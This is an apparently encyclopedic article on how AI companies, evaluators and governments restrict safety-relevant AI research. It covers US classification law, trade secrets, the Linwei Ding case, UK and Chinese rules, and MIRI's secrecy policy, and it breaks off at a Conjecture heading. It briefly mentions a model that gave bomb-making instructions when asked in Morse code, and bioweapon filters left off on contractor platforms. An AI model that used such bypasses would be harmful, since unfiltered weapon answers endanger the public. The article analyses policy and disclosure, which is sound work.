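# Information classification and access controls for safety-relevant AI research

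## What is restricted, and for what reasons

Information classification assigns information to categories that determine who may see it and how they must handle it. Governments have long classified state secrets under laws that carry prison terms. AI companies also classify information, relying on contracts and computer permissions, and so do the outside organisations that test AI models. Much of the information they restrict concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time, and a good part of it comes from safety work. For example, a good test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon produces a file of questions and answers about making one.

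### Five kinds of material

The clearest example of restricted information is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run and adapt the model without doing their own research. Weights are easy to locate, since a company can keep them on a few secured servers. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, includes a set of non-binding plans from October 2024 on its policy page. Under these plans, an employee could access the weights only for a limited time, with a stated justification, a hardware security device and approval from more than one person.

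Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, are much harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, includes new model architectures, ways of cleaning training data and methods for running a model more cheaply. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned of the technique before its publication would not have gained a finished model, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on, provided it had the computing power and the engineers. A valuable insight can also be brief. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on, could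 leak through an overheard phone call.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as weapons development or a cyberattack. Its records include the questions, transcripts of the model's answers, and scores. If a biology test asks a model to find the error in a laboratory procedure for growing a pathogen, the transcript may contain a working correction, while the score shows only how often the model succeeded. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a research agenda that came out of a conference, makes a similar distinction. It suggests that companies and countries may find it in their own interest to tell others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. Test questions also need protection because a developer who knows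 them can prepare a model for the test.

Companies also hold records of where their safeguards fail. Some failures take only a few words to describe. Song and colleagues mention a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that became known only after its release. Other failures last for months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its filters had not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, and roughly 50,000 people had access. Describing the gap while it was open would have shown anyone who wanted unfiltered answers that they could get them through this contract work.

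The newest kind of material is discoveries that models make. In a joint statement of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. A little over four months earlier, Anthropic had published similar work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. The kind of material is therefore a poor guide, by itself, to how tightly access should be restricted.

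### Four reasons for restriction

The danger in such material is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom defined it as a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. The obvious example is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Bostrom also included the mere idea that something is possible, and the act of drawing attention to an especially potent item among many that are already public. An evaluator who picks out the ten most useful papers on a pathogen creates what Bostrom called an attention hazard, even though anyone can read the papers.

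Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad. His typology includes embarrassment and a firm's loss of intellectual property, and he set out to catalogue harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness. Calling a document an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether to restrict it, or for whose sake. It helps to distinguish four reasons for restricting information.

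Attack methods, weapons details and unfixed gaps in safeguards are restricted to prevent misuse, the reason most specific to this field. Protecting commercial advantage is mainly a reason to restrict training methods, which a company can claim as trade secrets. The law protects trade secrets if they are commercially valuable and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret.

A third reason is a promise to a partner. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, test their internal models and examine non-public evidence. According to a METR thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR may therefore have to withhold a fact that it considers harmless, because the fact belongs to one of the companies.

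Companies may also restrict information to avoid embarrassment, a motive that has nothing to do with weapons. Any company with a record like that of the unfiltered contractor chats has this motive, though Anthropic published that episode. A company that hid such a record could call it security-sensitive, perhaps truthfully, and outsiders would have trouble telling the motives apart.

Several of these reasons can easily apply to one document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, provides for public risk reports with some redactions. Anthropic says it will redact, for example, details of its training methods and of organisations it works with. A passage on training is commercially valuable and might also help someone build a dangerous model. Anthropic may have promised to keep a partner's name confidential. If the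 same report described a safeguard failure, the risks of misuse and embarrassment would both be reasons to restrict that passage.

The reason matters because it bears on who can safely read a passage and on when the restriction should end.

| Reason | Whom the restriction should keep out | Who can still have access | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | People who might do harm, and channels through which they could obtain the material | Safeguard builders, defenders, responsible officials | Once a fix or defence is in place, or once secrecy no longer slows anyone down |
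| Protecting commercial advantage | Competitors | Reviewers and regulators who accept confidentiality terms | When the technique becomes public or obsolete |
| Keeping a promise | Anyone whom the agreement excludes | Anyone whom the partner approves | When the agreement expires or the partner consents |
| Avoiding embarrassment | Critics, customers, the press | Everyone, unless another reason also applies | At once |

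The risk of misuse, unlike commercial secrecy, can also be a reason to share information more widely. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's policy includes a plan to identify the most worrying threat pathways and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

How long a restriction is useful also varies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that an insight gives its holder an advantage for anything from weeks to years, a period they call its shelf life. Some restrictions meant to prevent misuse may also be useful only briefly. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, but the company's Logan Graham expected other developers to release comparable models within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model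 due to hacking risks* (2026). After that, holding back one company's model does much less to keep the ability from attackers. When to lift restrictions on the cryptographic weaknesses depends on how fast the world replaces the vulnerable systems. OpenAI and Anthropic aim to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027.

If a company marks a whole report with one category, the restrictions for the most sensitive paragraph apply to all of it, so a partner's name can stay hidden for as long as a weapons detail. Recording the reason for restricting each passage takes more work, but it lets the company release the less sensitive passages.

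### One evaluation report, from its author to the public

Suppose a researcher at an AI company has written up tests of how much a new model helps with building a biological weapon. She first classifies the report by choosing a category that determines who may read it and how it must be handled. A label, such as a line at the top of each page, shows the category. The label doesn't prevent anyone from opening the file, so the company also needs an access control, a rule or technical barrier that determines which people or programs can open it.

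Under the need-to-know rule, a colleague can read the evaluation report only if his work requires it, even if he is senior and the company has vetted him. If he is building the filter that must block the model's dangerous answers, he needs the transcripts. If he is planning the launch, he probably needs only the score and the conclusion.

The company may also place all its biological testing in a compartment, a separately restricted body of information with its own list of authorised people. A colleague who tests the model for cyberattacks would then have no access to the biology report, even if both teams' documents carried the same label. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included clearance levels, data classification, permissions for each role, and compartments to limit how much a single attacker or disloyal employee could reach.

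Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that one training recipe can exist as code, as a document and as knowledge in its developers' heads, so locking a file closes only one route and does not stop a colleague from talking. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as careless conversation, as highly feasible for every class of adversary, from amateurs to the most capable states. These ratings are the judgements of 20 people, not a count of actual leaks, but they explain why need-to-know rules have to cover what staff say as well as what they open.

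An outside reviewer needs enough material to test the conclusion. For example, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that a model might automate research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had a version that included five passages Anthropic redacted for the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

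The public comes last and sees only the redacted text. These readers cannot tell whether a missing passage would have changed their minds, but a reviewer who has seen it can help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents inside the four participating companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where explicitly noted. The public still has to take METR's word for this, but no longer has to rely on the companies' word alone.

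### Secrecy against scrutiny

Restricting a finding lowers the chance that someone will misuse it, but also reduces the number of people who can find a mistake in it. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Part of METR's own confidence came from evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's tests. People who saw only the conclusion would have been right to believe it, but could not have known that the argument for it was weak. If a report on a more capable model had the same weakness, its conclusion could be wrong and those readers would have no way to tell.

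Withholding test questions and methods also makes replication harder. Song and colleagues describe the measurement of AI risk as a young science that generally lacks standardisation and repeatability, and note that simple choices in test design can change the result a great deal. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the questions and methods behind it. Yet publishing the questions would encourage developers to train for them, and publishing the methods might teach others how to get dangerous answers out of a model. Song and colleagues prefer an evaluation in which the tester cannot see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the tester runs. This protects both sides from each other but does not help an outside scientist who wants to repeat the work.

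Selective sharing is a partial solution. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) recommends that companies give cleared staff and relevant government agencies information about the abilities, tests and safety measures of their internal systems. This lets more people examine the evidence with little risk of misuse. How well it works depends on whom the company gives access to and whether those people are free to disagree in public.

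The effect on defence is harder to judge, because defenders and attackers often want the same information. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations, including major software vendors, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier called this in many respects the responsible disclosure that security researchers have long urged. But defenders outside the chosen group had to wait for others to fix the flaws.

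OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found cryptographic weaknesses but withheld the methods, after consulting the US government on what to disclose and when. The announcement created an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, because knowing that a search can succeed gives potential attackers a reason to begin one. Complete silence, however, would have left everyone else with less reason to hurry in replacing the vulnerable systems. Whether the companies disclosed the right amount depends largely on how soon others could find the weaknesses unaided, which outsiders cannot estimate well without the details.

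Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and pursue it harder. Strict protection is also burdensome, particularly for algorithmic insights. At the upper end of RAND's scale of security levels, it includes isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to weigh such burdens against an insight's value and its potential for misuse. An organisation over-classifies information when it restricts it more tightly than the likely harm from disclosure warrants. This reduces checking and slows work while adding little safety.

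## How government classification differs from commercial confidentiality

An AI company can restrict an evaluation report without anyone's permission and for almost any reason, including to avoid embarrassment. A US official can classify a document only if it meets conditions set by executive order. One condition is that the information must be owned by, produced by or for, or under the control of the US government. Most research inside AI companies doesn't meet that condition, so the government cannot classify it. The main exception is nuclear weapons information.

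### Executive Order 13526

US classification policy rests mostly on presidential orders. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. Barack Obama signed the current one, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. It was still in force in August 2026, when Michael Thomas described it in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* as the source of the rules. Thomas directs the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the system and published the piece. President Trump has told agency heads to report any policies that lead staff to classify more than national security requires, according to ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*.

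Under the order, an official can classify information for the first time only if four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, which belongs to the President, the Vice President, designated agency heads and officials, and people to whom they delegate it in writing. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must also fall under one of eight subjects, such as weapons systems, cryptology, vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security, or weapons of mass destruction. Finally, the official must reasonably expect that unauthorised disclosure would damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the official must leave the information unclassified.

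The list of subjects is broad enough to cover much of the sensitive work in AI safety. A transcript about growing a pathogen could fall under weapons of mass destruction, and a new attack on encryption could fall under cryptology. The authority to classify also extends beyond the security agencies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Obama Designates and Limits Original Classifiers*, the departments of health and agriculture, the environment agency and the White House science office all kept this authority in 2009. Whether a private AI company's information can be classified therefore usually depends on the government's link to it.

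The official must also choose one of three levels. Confidential applies if disclosure would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies. The order defines damage as harm to national defence or foreign relations. It gives no scale for telling serious damage from exceptionally grave damage, so two careful officials could put the same transcript at different levels.

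Most people who mark government documents make no such judgement. An analyst who summarises a Secret report in a memo carries the report's marking over to the memo. This derivative classification requires regular training but no original classification authority. She may instead follow a classification guide, which lists the facts about a subject that staff must classify, at what level and for how long. Guides make decisions consistent, but if a guide is too cautious, everyone who follows it repeats the mistake.

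Each classified document must show its level, who classified it, why, when the classification ends, and which portions are classified and which are not. The classifying official sets the date or event that ends the classification. If the official can't settle on an earlier one, the classification lasts 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Records of permanent historical value are normally declassified automatically after 25 years, but agency heads can exempt information that would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction. The order forbids indefinite classification, but key design concepts of these weapons can stay classified even after 50 years, so their classification may be nearly indefinite in practice.

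Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They can still classify an embarrassing document if they have a valid security reason. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. Officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently break these rules risk the same kinds of discipline as those who leak, from a reprimand to dismissal.

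To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. The government's strictest compartments are special access programs. Unless the President authorises otherwise, only six senior officials or their principal deputies can create one, and they must review it every year. They generally have to find first that the threat to the information is exceptional. At a company, an administrator can create a compartment by changing the permissions on a folder.

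People with access who think a classification is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Their agency must protect them from retribution, offer them an impartial review and tell them that they can appeal to an interagency panel. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a document for declassification and can appeal to the same panel. Its rulings bind the whole government unless the President overturns them. But the process is slow. ISOO reported more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of which were there because an agency had missed its deadline. The order gives nobody a right to sue, but a person who requests records under the Freedom of Information Act can ask a judge to review whether the agency classified them properly.

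### Nuclear data, unclassified controls and secret patents

Restricted Data has a different legal basis, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed it from the category. Data can meet this definition even if the government does not own it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the Act covers it as soon as someone creates it, even if no official has seen it. Executive Order 13526 does not change these rules, and a President cannot change them by order. The Act gives the Department of Energy authority over Restricted Data throughout the government.

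The Act reaches very far, but under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide whether its definition covers information that people in the United States generated without a government contract. They must make the decision in writing and may not delegate it. An older version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), also required the department to publish a notice whenever it classified private information, and to word the notice so that it protected both national security and the private party.

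The government tested this power against the press in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, but wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

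The injunction did not keep the information secret for long. Other people worked out similar information, and in September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter that described much of it. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so it remains uncertain whether the Constitution lets the government suppress nuclear information that a private person has derived from public sources. The case also illustrates that an injunction against one publisher doesn't prevent other people from working out the same information.

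Government agencies must also protect some information that is not classified. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) replaced the various agency markings for such material, which includes information about privacy and security. An agency can use the Controlled Unclassified Information category, which is separate from the three classification levels, only where a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy calls for protection. Readers need a lawful government purpose but not a security clearance. The system does not cover a company's own records, which neither came from an agency nor were created for one, but it may cover parts of a test report that the company writes for an agency.

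Patent law also lets the government impose secrecy on private research. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows applications that might affect national security to defence and other designated agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret, even if the government owns no part of it. The order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. An applicant who wilfully discloses the invention risks up to two years in prison and the loss of the patent. This process does not cover a training method that a company never tries to patent.

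### Trade secrets, contracts and company labels

Most AI companies keep such methods as trade secrets instead. US federal law requires the owner of a trade secret to take reasonable measures to protect it. The information must also have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The owner does not have to register the secret or get official approval. A court decides whether the information qualifies only if the owner sues or prosecutors bring charges. Competitors may still discover the same thing independently or work it out by studying a product they have bought.

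This test fits a new training method, which a rival would pay for, better than it fits dangerous material. Suppose a model's answer corrects a mistake in a procedure for growing a pathogen. The company might show that the whole set of test questions has commercial value, since a competitor would save money by copying it, but the single answer may be worthless to any lawful business. Criminal trade secret theft also requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner. An employee who posted the answer online to prove a point might not have that intent, however much harm the post could do.

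An employment contract or non-disclosure agreement can cover information that has no commercial value, and outside evaluators can sign non-disclosure agreements too. A company can dismiss an employee who breaks the agreement, sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosure. But breach of contract alone does not lead to prison, and the agreement binds only the people who signed it. Whistleblower laws also limit a company's power to stop its staff from giving information to the authorities.

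Knowledge in people's heads is harder still to control. California, where several leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge cannot block someone from a new job merely because of what that person knows. A researcher who moves to a rival must keep the old employer's secrets, but that employer can rarely tell whether a good suggestion at the new company came from general skill or from a confidential experiment.

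A company's internal labels have no legal force of their own, and managers can create or abolish them at will. But in court, labels and access controls help prove that the company took reasonable measures to protect the material and that an employee knew it was confidential. Trade secret law therefore gives companies a reason to restrict too much. A company that protects a valuable document too loosely may lose its rights in it, but the law has no penalty for restricting a harmless one.

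### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors used trade secret law against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

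During the same period, Ding discussed a senior post at a young Chinese technology company and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that prosecutors also said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, to make it look as if he were at the office. The documents were not safety research, but the same law would protect a commercially valuable evaluation method.

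Prosecutors claimed that only 105 of the documents Ding took were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The defence argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that nobody had proved Ding sold them. The jury rejected this position, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Broad access inside a company therefore doesn't necessarily destroy a trade secret, although a defendant can use it as an argument. A company that records who needs each document will be able to answer that argument more easily.

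In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence of such intent or knowledge but upheld the trade secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors may likewise be unable to prove that an employee who takes an AI company's secrets to a foreign start-up meant to help the state or knew the theft would do so, in which case the maximum sentence is 10 years per count instead of 15.

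Ding's actual sentence was much shorter. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years and the defence for home confinement, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that on 1 September he imposed 12 months minus one day, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reported a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported $2,500.

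Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in October, in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, that the sanctions covered five Chinese entities. Sanctions for trade secret theft are recent. The department first used a dedicated statute on such theft in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Sanctions can put pressure on foreign businesses that a US criminal court would struggle to reach.

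Theft of government secrets can lead to far longer sentences. Jinchao Wei, a former US Navy sailor, was sentenced to 200 months for espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*. Prosecutors had accused him of selling national defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000. The case of Chenguang Gong falls between the two. Gong, an engineer, stole trade secrets on missile detection that a company had developed for the US government, and he received 46 months, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. The three men's actions and the material involved differed, so the gap in their sentences doesn't measure the difference between the laws. It does suggest that someone who steals research from a private AI company may face much less prison time than someone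 who sells military secrets, even if the research is also dangerous.

### The regimes compared

The table sets the two forms of government classification beside what a private company can do alone.

| | Executive Order 13526 | Restricted Data | Company confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential order, with criminal penalties in separate statutes | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Trade secret law, contracts and company policy |
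| Decision-maker | Officials with original authority; other staff carry their markings forward | The Act covers the data from creation; the Energy Secretary or Deputy decides on private work | The company; a court may later decide whether a trade secret existed |
| Test | Government link, listed subject and describable damage to national security | Nuclear subject matter within the Act's definition | Commercial value and reasonable protection for trade secrets; any agreed definition for contracts |
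| Vetting | Government clearance, non-disclosure agreement and need to know | Government clearance and need to know | Whatever the company chooses |
| Penalties | Discipline under the order; prison under laws such as the Espionage Act | Up to 10 years in prison, or life for intent to injure the US or aid a foreign nation | Dismissal and damages; up to 10 years for trade secret theft, or 15 for economic espionage |
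| Expiry | A set date or event, usually within 25 years; longer for some weapons information | No set date; ends when the government declassifies the data | When a trade secret becomes public, or when a contract's terms end |
| Appeal | Review in the agency, then an interagency panel | Review within the government under Energy Department rules | None, unless the company or a contract provides one |
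| Outside oversight | ISOO, Congress, and courts in public-records cases | Energy Department oversight of other agencies, Congress and courts | Courts in a dispute, and any reviewers or regulators with access |

An employee who thinks a government secret should be public can use a formal procedure that protects against retribution, whereas one who thinks the same of a company document depends on the employer's goodwill. But a company can release information faster. If its managers agree that a test result is harmless, they can publish it the same day, while an appeal against a government decision joins a backlog of more than a thousand.

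### The United Kingdom and China

The UK also has three tiers, but they differ from the American ones. Under the Cabinet Office's Government Security Classifications Policy, OFFICIAL covers most government work, SECRET covers information that needs protection against highly capable attackers, and TOP SECRET covers the most sensitive information. Staff can add the marking SENSITIVE to OFFICIAL information that needs extra care, without moving it up a tier. The policy is administrative, so the criminal penalties come from statutes. The Official Secrets Act 1989 provides for up to two years in prison, mainly for officials and government contractors who disclose damaging information. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person who obtains or discloses protected information for a foreign power, with a purpose that harms the UK, can receive a life sentence. Information can count as protected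 even if the government does not own it, provided it would be reasonable to expect restrictions on it for the country's safety. Stealing a trade secret for a foreign power carries up to 14 years in prison. British criminal law could therefore protect a dangerous evaluation transcript from a private laboratory even if the government has not classified it.

The line between state and commercial secrets is less distinct in China. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers matters of national security and national interests whose disclosure could cause harm, including economic development, science and technology. Its three levels of classification normally last up to 30, 20 and 10 years. Every organisation and citizen must protect state secrets. The revised law also provides for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but whose release would have adverse effects. National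 or provincial secrecy authorities decide unclear or disputed cases, so anyone who objects has no independent panel to turn to. Supplying state secrets to a foreign organisation can lead to life imprisonment, or to death in the gravest cases. Commercial research at an AI company in China could become a state secret because of its importance to the economy, a much broader ground than the American test of harm to defence or foreign relations.

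### Could the US government classify a company's transcript?

Suppose a US company tests a new model, and one transcript contains a working correction to a procedure for producing a biological weapon. The company paid for the test and ran it on its own computers, with no government contract. On the plain wording of the order, no official can classify the transcript, because the government does not own or control it and nobody produced it for the government. This holds even though the subject is on the order's list and an official could easily describe the damage that disclosure might do.

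The government still has some influence over such a transcript. If the text counts as controlled technical data, export control law may forbid the company to send it abroad or show it to foreign employees. Officials can also ask the company to restrict it voluntarily. Neither gives the transcript a classification level or protection under government secrecy laws, so the company relies mainly on its own access controls and contracts to keep it confidential.

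The answer becomes less certain if the company sends a copy to a government agency for advice. Any analysis the agency writes is the government's own product, and an official can classify it. The agency also controls the copy in its files. It is less clear whether this gives the agency control of the information in the company's original, because the order does not define "control". An official might argue that it does. The company could reply that lending a document doesn't give the borrower power over the lender's copy, which seems the more natural reading. Both sides would benefit from settling the point in writing before the company sends anything.

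Classifying the analysis could also keep it from engineers who need it. If the agency found that the correction in the transcript was more useful to an attacker than the company had realised, it could not share that finding with any engineers building the model's safeguards who lacked a clearance. The company might have to repair its model on the basis of a vague warning.

Suppose the company ran the same test under a contract with the Department of Defense. The transcript would meet the ownership condition because the company produced it for the government. If the contract came with a classification guide, trained company staff would mark the transcript as the guide directed. If nobody had expected such a result, the company would have to protect the transcript and send it promptly to the appropriate agency, which would have 30 days to decide. An official would still need to describe the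 likely damage and choose a level. The official could classify even a transcript made up entirely of public facts if their combination revealed something dangerous that the separate facts did not.

Once an official had classified the transcript, employees without a clearance could no longer read it, including the person who wrote the test questions. However, the model could probably write the correction again. If it gave the same answer the next day to a customer with no link to the government, the new text would be private information, which the government would have no clear power to classify under the order. Under the order, the unauthorised release of similar information does not automatically declassify the original, so the government's copy could remain Secret while customers read the same correction. To prevent that, the company would have to change the model or its safeguards.

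The answer is different for nuclear content, even in purely private work. If the transcript described the design of an atomic weapon, it could be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy would decide, in writing, whether it was. The rule refers to information that "persons" have generated, and a company might argue that a model is not a person, although its employees chose the questions and ran the test. A company that wanted to publish the text could also raise the constitutional objection that the *Progressive* case left open. Until someone settled these points, a cautious company would treat the transcript as Restricted Data, because it is a crime to pass on such data with reason to believe that it would help a foreign nation.

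Congress has created no comparable category for biology. Instructions for spreading a pathogen might endanger as many people as a bomb design, but if a private company's model produces them in an internal test, the company decides who may read them.

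## Written secrecy rules at three research organisations: MIRI, Conjecture and METR

The law leaves most decisions about private AI research to whoever holds it, so an organisation's own rules matter. Three research organisations have published theirs, in varying detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Conjecture, a start-up, wrote rules for their own work on alignment, the problem of making highly capable AI systems act as people intend. METR tests other developers' models, so its most sensitive information belongs to those developers.

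### MIRI: secret unless released

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), published under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares, added that release would usually depend on a specific safety benefit. The update set no secrecy levels or time limits and did not say who would make the decision. Unlike information handled by a US official under Executive Order 13526, a result at MIRI stayed secret if a researcher was in doubt and did nothing.

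MIRI preferred to wait before publishing partly because nobody could predict where its ideas would lead. The institute was looking for basic concepts that would let people reason clearly about highly capable AI. Soares thought they might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to share such a discovery as widely as possible. But the concepts might also resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to inventing programs that can. Publishing an idea like that could, perhaps many years later, help other developers build dangerous systems sooner.

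Soares also believed that secrecy helped researchers think. He and some colleagues had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked through. At MIRI retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. These reports came from MIRI's own staff, and Soares did not compare what open and closed sessions produced.

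Much of Soares's argument was about saving time. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders is slow, and he thought few people would benefit from them yet. He compared MIRI's results to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which were far less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them. A rule that keeps harmless notes internal for this reason over-classifies by design, but little is lost if nobody outside wants them.

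MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would have more difficulty attracting and assessing new researchers, get less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and give donors less evidence that its work deserved support. It still predicted that the policy would speed up its research significantly.

*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. Ben Pace thought the decision sensible if MIRI wanted only to make research progress, but a very bad strategy for building up the field. Another commenter, TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on related problems and worried about spending it rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Donald Hobson noted that future researchers learn the subject from MIRI's published work, and suggested posting even rough notes once MIRI was confident they were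 safe. Posting rough notes would have addressed the complaint about writing time, but not the fear that an idea's dangers might take years to appear.

In May 2019, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that work on its non-public research had "continued apace". MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that by December 2020 Soares had concluded that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, partly because it was moving too slowly.

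This is only weak evidence against the predicted speed-up, because nobody knows how fast the same people would have worked in the open. Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory, and he did not mention secrecy as a cause. The policy did make the failure harder to learn from. MIRI published the verdict without the technical work behind it, so outside researchers could not judge which explanation was right or recognise the same dead end if they reached it.

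The feared loss of funding is easier to check. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and about $2 million from others by its December update. It decided it didn't need a formal fundraiser that winter. Donors could still read some of its work, including new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning under uncertainty, although MIRI warned that its public research wasn't representative of all its research. In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its main priorities, which meant explaining its views to as broad an audience as possible.

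Secrecy towards the public can also lead to secrecy between colleagues. The 2018 rule should have made conversation inside MIRI easier, because researchers could share an idea with each other before anyone had assessed its dangers. An earlier practice apparently had the opposite effect. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, written by a researcher who worked at the institute from 2015 to 2017, describes an instruction not even to ask colleagues what they were working on, since the question might force someone to reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were supposed to tell an executive about their projects instead, who could put people with similar work in touch. If this one person's recollection is accurate, the practice hid very little of value to a rival and made it harder for colleagues to help each other. One reader objected that staff could say they had a secret project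 without saying what it was.

### Conjecture: secret, private or public

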